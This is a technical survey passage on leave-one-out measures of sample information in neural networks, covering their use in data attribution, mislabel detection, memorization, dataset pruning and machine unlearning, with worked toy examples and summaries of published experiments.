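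In a second test, the researchers knew which training images caused the network's errors. They put a small black-and-white patch in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels to the next class, which taught the network to misclassify any image with the patch. They then used each method to look for the 50 altered training images responsible for each misclassified test image. The score of Tailor and colleagues found all of them, the influence function found 6%, and TRAK found about 1%, which is no better than chance. However, simply comparing the network's internal features for the test image and each training image found 98.5%, so the test may measure little more than whether a method can detect the patch.

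F-SI would probably miss these images. If one of the 50 is removed, the network can still learn the same behavior from the other 49. Even removing all 50 would change its predictions little on ordinary inputs, which have no patch.

### Wrong labels, rare cases and memorization

A one-weight model shows why mislabeled samples score high. Suppose its three training inputs all equal 1 and have labels 1, 1 and −1, where the −1 is a mistake. The least-squares weight is the average of the labels, w = 1/3.

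| Removed label | Weight afterwards | Shift | SI with unit noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong) | 1 | 2/3 | 0.22 |
| 1 (right) | 0 | 1/3 | 0.06 |

The wrong label pulls against the other two, so removing it moves the weight twice as far as removing a right one, and SI grows with the square of that distance. With n identical inputs and one wrong label, removing the wrong label shifts the weight by 2/n and removing a right one shifts it by 2/(n(n − 1)), so the wrong label's SI is (n − 1)² times that of a right one. For ten inputs this is a factor of 81, although the wrong label's SI has fallen to 0.02. Wrong labels should therefore stand out most clearly among many similar samples.

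The score rises when a label disagrees with the others, though, whether or not that label is wrong. If two of the three labels had been wrong, the single correct one would have scored 0.22. Sample c in the first section, which was correctly labeled and the only one of its kind, had an SI of 0.5, higher than that of the wrong label here.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea by giving random wrong labels to 10% of the samples in three tasks of 1,000 images each: handwritten 4s and 9s, cats and dogs, and cassava leaves. They kept the validation labels clean. In all three tasks, the mislabelled images had higher F-SI scores on average. They published histograms but no detection rates, so it is hard to say how many correct images a person would have to check to find most of the mistakes. Random errors are also an easy case, since human labelling mistakes raised Laplace Sample Information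 less than random ones did, and the same may be true of F-SI.

Harutyunyan's thesis does report how well another method detects wrong labels. An auxiliary network predicts each sample's training gradient without seeing its label, and a large gap between the predicted and actual gradients suggests that the label is wrong. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were changed at random, a mislabeled sample had a larger gap than a correctly labeled one in more than 99% of random pairs. When the errors instead followed a fixed pattern from one class to another, the mislabeled sample had the larger gap in 91.1% of pairs.

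Like mislabelled images, adversarial images tend to score high. These are images with changes too small to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) used a fine-tuned ResNet-18 to make them from 100 of the 1,000 cat and dog photographs, and kept the correct labels. They then computed the scores with a fresh ResNet-18, and the altered images scored higher on average than the others. They conclude that F-SI can detect adversarial examples. That seems too strong, because mislabelled and rare images also score high.

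Rare images and mistakes are hard to separate for a deeper reason, which Feldman and Zhang (2020) investigated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They define the memorization of a training sample as

mem(i) = P(correct on xᵢ after training with zᵢ) − P(correct on xᵢ after training without zᵢ)

where "correct" means matching the given label, even if that label is wrong. If 95% of networks that saw an image reproduce its label, but only 15% of those that did not, its score is 0.8. This is another leave-one-out comparison. Unlike F-SI, it looks at the prediction for the sample itself.

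Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given sample to those trained without it. About 32% of the images in ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million photographs, had a memorization score of at least 0.3. These included atypical images as well as mislabelled or ambiguous ones. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. As a group, the memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled.

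The benefit was often confined to very few test images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the researchers found 1,015 pairs in which one training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Most of these test images depended on a single training image. Such an effect would barely show up in F-SI, which averages over all 10,000 test images.

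As a shortcut, they also tried training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. The number of CIFAR-100 images with memorization scores above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38. The earlier layers had already learned from the labels, so leaving a sample out when retraining the last layer made almost no difference. Any score computed on frozen features could have the same problem if the network that produced the features was trained on the same samples.

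Language models need a different approach, because nobody can retrain a large one thousands of times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization by compression. A model that gives a text a probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

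memorized bits = log₂( max(p_trained, p_reference) / p_reference )

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a text and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorized 40 bits of it. A sum that any competent model can work out does not count as memorized, even if it appeared in the training data.

Unlike F-SI, this measure has an absolute scale. It also requires no retraining. But the information it measures is unique only relative to the reference model, not to the other training samples. If a text appears twice, both copies can count as memorized, whereas a leave-one-out score would be close to zero for each. Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates before their experiments on real text.

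Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small GPT-style models on random token sequences, which offer nothing to generalize from. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence contained 704 bits, so a model with a million parameters could store roughly 5,100 of them. Given 50,000 sequences, it could store only about 72 bits of each on average. Memorization per sample also fell with real text as the dataset grew. Morris and colleagues predict that for most modern language models, an attacker who looks only at the loss can't tell whether an average text was in the training data, though this may not hold for unusual texts.

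The capacity figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels, in which a different family of transformers stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

None of these measures shows where in the weights the memorized content is stored. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) looked for it using the Fisher matrix, the same kind of matrix that links SI and F-SI. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly a small movement in that direction changes the predictions. Because the matrix is an average over all the samples, directions that affect the predictions for many samples should have large eigenvalues, while those that affect only one sample should have small ones.

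The researchers added 500 images of pure noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-20 until it classified everything correctly. They then kept only the strongest Fisher directions in the first layer. With about 45 directions left, the network's accuracy was almost at its maximum on real images but only about 30% on the noise images. They found no such separation in the last layer.

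Wrong labels were harder to isolate. In a later convolutional layer, the method separated them well only if the researchers computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled samples, which may not be known in practice. Mislabelled photographs contributed to strong and weak directions in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones, unlike the noise images, which contributed mostly to the weak directions.

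F-SI likewise gives little weight to movement in weak directions. A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" affects predictions on other cats and gets a high score. An image of pure noise affects almost no predictions except the one on itself, so its F-SI may be low even though the network has memorized it completely. Bernstein and colleagues stress that their method isn't unlearning, because it can't make a network forget selected samples.

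### Removing redundant samples

If most samples have low scores, it should be possible to delete many of them without much loss. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried this on 1,000 handwritten 4s and 9s with four strategies:

- score the samples once and remove the least informative
- remove the least informative 5%, score the rest again, and repeat
- remove the most informative
- remove samples at random

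Removing the least informative samples had little effect on test accuracy at first, while removing the most informative lowered it the most. Computing the scores requires no training, so one can prune the data before training any network. Scores from a model with one hidden layer were also used to choose samples for a model with two, which gave almost identical results.

Rescoring helped greatly once the researchers had removed many samples. Deleting one of two copies raises the other's score, so rescoring keeps the remaining copy from being deleted. Removing samples in batches of 5% can still delete both copies if they fall into the same batch, so smaller batches are safer.

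Once more than 80% of the samples were removed, keeping only the most informative ones now gave worse accuracy than keeping only the least informative. Harutyunyan explains that the first strategy leaves a small number of hard, atypical or mislabelled digits, while the second leaves easy, typical ones. With 200 samples or fewer, a classifier learns more from typical digits. This is consistent with the scores, which measure what a sample adds when all the others are present. In the three-sample example, c has the highest score, but a model trained on c alone is right on only 10% of new inputs, compared with 90% for a model trained on a alone.

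In recent theory, whether to keep hard or easy samples also depends on how much data there is. In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) analyses a linear classifier with Gaussian inputs and calls a sample hard if it lies close to the boundary drawn by a guiding model. If the guiding model is accurate, training uses the squared error, and the number of samples P is much larger than the number of input dimensions N, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest samples. With 40 dimensions and 40,000 samples, that is 80. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/P, compared with 1/√P for training on everything. When data is scarce, it is best to keep some fraction of the easiest samples if the guiding model is very good, and to keep everything if it isn't. In 2022, Ben Sorscher and co-authors had predicted a similar switch from easy to hard samples as data grows.

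The labels in Dohmatob's classification result are all correct, so hard samples are never mislabelled. Noisy labels can favour keeping easy samples instead. In one example in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026), a model trained on all the data has mediocre accuracy, and discarding the samples it misclassifies and retraining reduces the harm from the noise. In another, training only on samples far from the boundary works better than training on the full dataset. For regression, the optimal strategy in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) keeps a mixture of very easy and very hard samples.

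These theories don't apply directly to F-SI, because a sample near the boundary can have many copies and therefore a low score. But they may help explain why training on the middle third of CIFAR-10, ranked by Laplace Sample Information, gave better accuracy than training on the top third. For moderate pruning, a sensible procedure is to check the labels of the highest-scoring samples by hand, then remove the lowest-scoring samples in small batches and rescore after each batch.

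Choosing a very small training set calls for a different criterion. Tailor and colleagues compared the information lost when a group of samples is missing with the information gained by training on that group alone. They used each measure to pick 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Retraining on the images with the highest information gain gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random choice. Selecting by information loss did markedly worse than selecting by gain. TRAK reached only 15.7% and the influence function 23.2%, largely because they chose too many images from some classes and too few from others. Taking equal numbers from each class improved both substantially, but selecting by information gain still gave higher accuracy.

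## Using the same quantity to judge unlearning

Pruning a dataset only helps before training. If someone withdraws a photograph afterwards, deleting the file doesn't change the trained weights. Unlearning means changing those weights so that the network resembles one that was never trained on the withdrawn samples, which make up the forget set. Retraining from scratch on the remaining samples, the retain set, does this exactly, but for a large network it takes too much compute to repeat for every request.

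Unlearning therefore needs the same comparison as SI. Achille and Soatto, together with Aditya Golatkar at UCLA, used that comparison to define forgetting before they worked on unique information.

### What counts as forgetting

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) considers a digit-recognition network that has to forget the digit 9. Its owner could delete the output for 9, and no user would see that answer again. But the weights would still contain information about 9s, and someone with a copy of them might extract it. The paper therefore defines forgetting in terms of the weights.

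Let D be the full training set, D_r the retain set, and S the scrubbing operation, which can shift the weights w, add noise to them, or both. Scrubbing is perfect if

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ) = 0

The first distribution describes the scrubbed weights. The second describes weights trained on the retain set alone and then put through an operation S₀, so that noise can be added to these reference weights too. S₀ must not use the forget set. Otherwise it could retrain on all the data, and a network that had forgotten nothing would pass the test.

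When the divergence is zero, nobody can tell from the weights whether the network ever saw the forget set. When it is positive, it limits how many nats an attacker can extract about the forgotten data, on average over possible forget sets. The limit covers only information that the retain set doesn't supply. For example, if the data are photographs of faces, it doesn't count the fact that the forgotten faces have two eyes, because an attacker could guess that from the retained ones.

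Setting every weight to a constant would satisfy the criterion but make the network useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimize the loss on the retain set plus λ times the divergence. A larger λ gives more forgetting and less accuracy. Differential privacy is stricter than forgetting because it must protect every sample from the start of training, rather than only the samples selected afterwards.

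### How the bound relates to SI

Suppose that scrubbing shifts the weights to h(w) and adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and that the reference weights get the same kind of noise. Let w′ be the weights retrained on the retain set from the same random seed. The divergence is then at most

E[ ½ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′) ]

where E averages over random seeds. Now fix the seed, let the forget set be the single sample zᵢ, and leave out the shift. Then h(w) is w, w′ is w₋ᵢ, and the expression becomes ½ (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ), which is exactly SI. So SI bounds the information about a sample that remains to be removed after someone adds noise Σ to the weights and does nothing else.

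This link comes from comparing the formulas. Harutyunyan and colleagues run no unlearning experiments, and they cite the forgetting work only as a way to estimate how the weights change when a sample is missing.

Unlearning requires the owner to add the noise to the weights before releasing the network, whereas SI uses the noise only in a calculation and leaves the weights unchanged. A low SI is therefore no guarantee for a network released without noise.

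In the three-sample example, the weights are (1, 1) with sample c and (1, 0) without it. The table compares four ways to forget c, assuming that the right output for every new input is 1.

| Operation | Bound on what remains of c (nats) | Mean squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of variance 1 on both weights | 0.5 | 1 |
| Noise of variance 10 on both weights | 0.05 | 10 |
| Noise of variance 10 on the second weight only | 0.05 | 1 |
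| Shift by (0, −1), no noise | 0 | 0.1 |

Noise of variance 10 cuts the bound to a tenth, but it makes the outputs useless. Restricting the noise to the second weight gives the same bound with a tenth of the error, because c never affected the first weight. The shift is best, with an error of 0.1, the same as retraining would give. However, finding the exact shift requires w′, which unlearning is meant to avoid computing. Practical methods estimate the shift and add noise to cover the error in the estimate.

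### Why a score of zero can mislead

Sample a has an SI of 0 because b is a copy of it. If someone asks the network's owner to forget a, the network already meets the criterion. But deleting a alone doesn't remove the information that b also provides. If both are copies of one person's photograph, the forget set should contain both, and the bound is then 0.5 nats.

Separate requests are riskier. Suppose a request to delete a arrives on Monday and one to delete b on Tuesday, and the owner looks up both in a list of scores computed once on the full data. Both scores are 0, so the owner changes nothing, and the network keeps a first weight of 1 that none of the remaining data supports. Recomputing the score of b after deleting a gives 0.5, which shows that the network needs to change. Pruning also requires rescoring, but skipping it there lowers accuracy, whereas here it means the owner fails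 to honor two people's deletion requests.

### Forgetting a hundred faces

For a loss that is a quadratic function of the weights, Golatkar and colleagues derive an exact shift. Once training has converged, this shift is a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the retain-set loss to move the weights to that loss's minimum. In deep networks they replaced the curvature with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which proved too crude for computing the shift but good enough for deciding how much noise to add to each weight. Their "Fisher forgetting" therefore leaves out the shift and adds more noise to weights that matter less to the retain set. For sample c, nearly all the noise would go to the second weight, because a and b don't depend on that weight.

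The main test used Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities. The researchers pretrained a small convolutional network on 100 celebrities, fine-tuned it on the ten, and then tried to make it forget 100 images of one person. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Network | Error on forgotten images | Error on retained images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
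| Retrained without the 100 images | 15.3% | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| Trained further on the retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Fisher forgetting | 8.0% | 4.8% | 14.5% |

Successful forgetting should raise the error on the forgotten images to the retrained network's 15.3%, not to 100%, because a network can recognize a person from other photographs. Fisher forgetting raised it about halfway, to 8.0%, and made the network worse overall. The scrubbed network's error was still lower on the forgotten images than on new ones (14.5%), whereas the retrained network's error was higher on the forgotten images. This suggests that the scrubbed network retained some information about them.

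The bound on the remaining information was 3,300 nats, or about 48 bits per forgotten image. This doesn't rule out finding out whether an image was in the training set, which takes only one bit, but the true leakage may be far smaller. In a toy classification problem with few weights, where the researchers could use the full method, less than one nat remained. On CIFAR-10, the bound after forgetting 100 images was about 33,000 nats, and the test error rose to 19.8%, compared with 14.6% after retraining.

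Some simpler methods looked better on error rates alone. When the task was to forget a whole person, training the network to get those images wrong produced 100% error on them, the same as retraining. But the network relearned the images very quickly, so the information was probably still in the weights. Training on random labels left the network unusually uncertain about the forgotten images, which made them easier to pick out than before.

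### Adding a shift, and an attacker who sees only outputs

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, supply the missing shift by linearizing the network at its pretrained weights. This is the approximation that the 2021 paper later used to estimate w − w₋ᵢ. With D_f as the forget set, the shifted weights are

h(w) = w + P ∇f₀(D_f) M V

V contains the errors, prediction minus label, that a network trained only on the retain set would make on the forget set. P removes the components of the forgotten samples' gradients that lie in the span of the retained samples' gradients, so the shift does not change the linearized predictions on the retain set. The matrix M scales the result.

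For sample c, a network trained on a and b predicts 0 where the label is 1, so V is −1. The gradient of c is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to those of a and b, so M is 1. The shift is then (0, −1), as in the table above. The paper's main text reverses the sign of the forgotten samples' own term in V, which would move the second weight from 1 to 2 instead of to 0.

The linearized solution doesn't quite match the weights SGD finds, so the researchers apply a geometric correction. They then add noise with covariance λF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher matrix on the retain set.

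They give one bound for an attacker who has the weights and another for an attacker who can only send queries. When the scrubbed and reference networks get the same noise, these are

weights: ½ Δwᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δw

outputs: ½ Δfᵀ (JΣJᵀ)⁻¹ Δf

where Δw and Δf are the differences from the retrained network in weights and in outputs, and J holds the gradients of the outputs at the queries. The paper omits the factor ½, which makes its bounds twice as large as they need to be.

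With one forgotten sample and no shift, the first bound is SI. The second corresponds to F-SI but differs in two ways. It applies to particular queries instead of an average over new inputs, and its noise enters through the weights, so some outputs receive more noise than others. F-SI adds isotropic noise directly to the outputs.

The difference can be large. Suppose both weights have unit noise and an attacker sends the query (0, 0.1). Leaving out c changes the output by 0.1, which would amount to 0.005 nats with F-SI's unit output noise. But the weight noise gives this output a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the attacker can learn up to 0.5 nats, as much as from the query (0, 1). An attacker who finds inputs with small gradients may therefore learn a lot from small changes in the outputs.

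In small experiments, the researchers trained networks on 500 images in five classes from each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, and made them forget 25 images from one class. The new method beat Fisher forgetting on every measure, including the error on retained images and the time needed to relearn the forgotten ones. An attack that guessed from the outputs whether an image had been in the training set did about as well against these networks as against a retrained network. The output bound for one query was much lower than the weight bound at the same accuracy. Queries with the forgotten images leaked more information than other queries, which agrees with what Ye and colleagues later found for single samples.

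Golatkar and colleagues say that the method does not scale to production. With n retained images, c classes and w weights, its memory use grows as (nc)² and its running time as (nc)²w. F-SI has the same difficulty with large datasets because both methods need the kernel.

### Which samples are hard to unlearn

If SI measures what remains to be removed, samples with high scores should take more work to unlearn. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related prediction in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*. They unlearn by continuing to train on the retain set, and measure how many steps the network needs to resemble a retrained one.

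Their theory assumes that training adds Gaussian noise at every step. It measures the gap between two distributions with the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = (1 / (α − 1)) · ln E_Q[ (P/Q)^α ]

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence D_α becomes the KL divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, D_α is α times the KL divergence, and therefore α times SI. Sample c, with an SI of 0.5, has a Rényi divergence of 4 at α = 8.

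Sepahvand and colleagues bound the divergence between training with and without a sample by that sample's per-instance privacy loss. To compute the loss, one adds up a function of the length of the sample's gradient over all training steps. Since the Rényi divergence for α above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, the privacy loss is also an upper bound on the unsmoothed SI of the noisy training algorithm. The number of further training steps that suffices for unlearning is then

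k ≥ A ln( (B · P(x) + C · ε) / (δ − ε) )

where P(x) is the privacy loss of sample x, calculated at order 4α, and δ is the divergence one is willing to accept. The term ε reflects how far the original training was from its long-run distribution, and A, B and C are constants for a given α. Because of the logarithm, doubling a large privacy loss adds a fixed number of steps instead of doubling the work. The guarantee can't go below ε, however long one continues.

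The privacy loss can overestimate the influence of duplicates because it depends only on a sample's own gradients. In the three-sample example, the gradients of a and b start out as long as that of c, but shrink twice as fast because both samples update the same weight. With very small steps, the sum of the squared gradient lengths for a is half the sum for c. So a would have a substantial privacy loss even though its SI after convergence is 0.

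For the experiments, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and estimated every sample's privacy loss from 35 checkpoints of a single run. They ranked the samples and formed five forget sets of 1,000 images each: the lowest-ranked, the highest-ranked, and one around each quartile. For each set they trained further on the remaining data and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until the network came within 5% of a retrained one. They ran each configuration ten times and used three tests:

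- the error on the forget set
- an attack that guesses which samples were in the training set
- a test that hides noise patterns in the forget set and checks whether the network still responds to them

Forget sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn on all three tests. The pattern held for noisy training and for ordinary SGD, where the researchers had to assume a small amount of noise to calculate the scores. When measured by forget-set error, it also held for house numbers from SVHN, a vision transformer, and a variant of the unlearning method that pushes weights towards zero. The pattern was clear in sets of 100 images but began to weaken at 10,000, probably because the averages of such large sets are closer together.

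The rankings depended somewhat on the amount of assumed noise. On SVHN, the rankings at standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.001 had a correlation of 0.70, and reducing the noise further hardly changed the order.

Scores that take less compute, such as the gradient length at one checkpoint, correlated strongly with the privacy loss. But when the experiment used each score to pick the 600, 1,000 or 2,000 hardest samples, those picked using privacy loss took the longest to unlearn. The experiment did not include SI or F-SI, so it supports the general idea of leave-one-out difficulty but does not test the 2021 measure.

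The theory works less well for groups of samples. Sepahvand and colleagues calculated a privacy bound for each forget set, but the bound was the same for sets that clearly took different numbers of steps to unlearn. Averaging the individual scores predicted the order of the sets better than the group bound did. The average could still fail on a forget set full of duplicates, for the same reason as in the example of a and b.

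These results also conflict with the Lacuna experiment, where further training on the retain set left the error on forgotten images at 0%. Sepahvand and colleagues searched for a learning rate that made unlearning work well and trained for up to 25 epochs, which may explain the difference. They also found that, before unlearning, the loss rose along the straight line between the weights of the original network and those of a retrained one, and rose more for harder forget sets. After unlearning, the rise was about the same as between two separately retrained networks. This is better evidence than error rates alone, though it does not bound the remaining information.

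In *Position: Instance-Level Difficulty*, Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024) unlearned samples one at a time from a ResNet-18, using four methods on three image datasets. For three of the methods, samples that required a larger shift in the weights were harder to unlearn. The rank correlations between ease of unlearning and size of shift ranged from −0.43 to −0.81. The fourth method, SalUn, changes only selected weights and showed no consistent pattern. They found no link between difficulty and how closely a sample resembled the remaining data, which seems to contradict the idea that duplicates matter.

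But they wanted the network to change its answer on the forgotten sample, and retraining often wouldn't do that. A network retrained without a would still predict a correctly because of b. Forcing a mistake would move the network away from the retrained one and show an attacker which sample was removed. Their result is therefore weak evidence about difficulty in the sense of Golatkar and colleagues.

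Both studies used image classifiers. Sepahvand and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of language models, by Baluta and co-authors and by Barbulescu and Triantafillou, which found that the properties of the forget set affect how well unlearning works. Barbulescu and Triantafillou used this finding to design a better unlearning method.

### Soatto's later views on removing data

Soatto has since put more emphasis on preparing for removal before training. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote at Amazon, uses "disgorgement" to mean removing both improperly used data and its effects on a model. The paper divides the methods by when the developer has to act: after training, during training in case of later requests, or in advance so that nobody needs to remove anything.

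They are cautious about removing the influence of data after training. Retraining is too expensive, and a retrained model may behave differently enough to disrupt systems built on the old one. Unlearning can offer only probabilistic guarantees, and they say influence functions fail on large networks. They see more promise in starting from a "safe core" of data that will never need removal. If the remaining data changes the model only slightly, its influence is easier to estimate and remove. Linearization works under a similar condition.

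The second approach is to divide the data into shards and train a separate sub-model on each. When a request arrives, the developer deletes or retrains only the sub-models that used the data, which removes its influence completely. In one comparison over seven image tasks, this reduced the computation per request to as little as 0.3% of that for full retraining, but error was higher. Smaller shards reduce the computation per request but make the sub-models weaker. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023), which Soatto also co-wrote, applies the idea to image generators.

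Achille and colleagues define the third approach through the quantity from the 2021 paper. Training should keep the "unique information" in any group of samples below a small limit, so that an individual request requires no action. Their main example is differential privacy. It avoids the problem with duplicates because its limit must hold for every possible dataset, including one that contains b but not a, where b has an SI of 0.5. But the guarantee weakens as the group grows and can become meaningless for large groups, so they suggest combining differential privacy with shards.

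They acknowledge that limiting every sample's influence may make the model less accurate on unusual tasks and under-represented groups. Rare cases may depend on a few influential samples, as Feldman and Zhang found for memorized images.

In a 2024 interview for Semafor's *‘Disgorgement’: Amazon researchers suggest ways to get rid of bad AI data*, Soatto repeated the objection to deleting the output for 9: "It's not just a matter of masking the result". But a model that has properly forgotten a text may still produce something similar, because the text may be the likely answer to a prompt even if the model never saw it. Achille and colleagues insist this is not a bug. A developer could block such outputs, but they point out that this would make the removed data less private. People could find clues in the gaps in the model's answers about what someone had asked to have removed.
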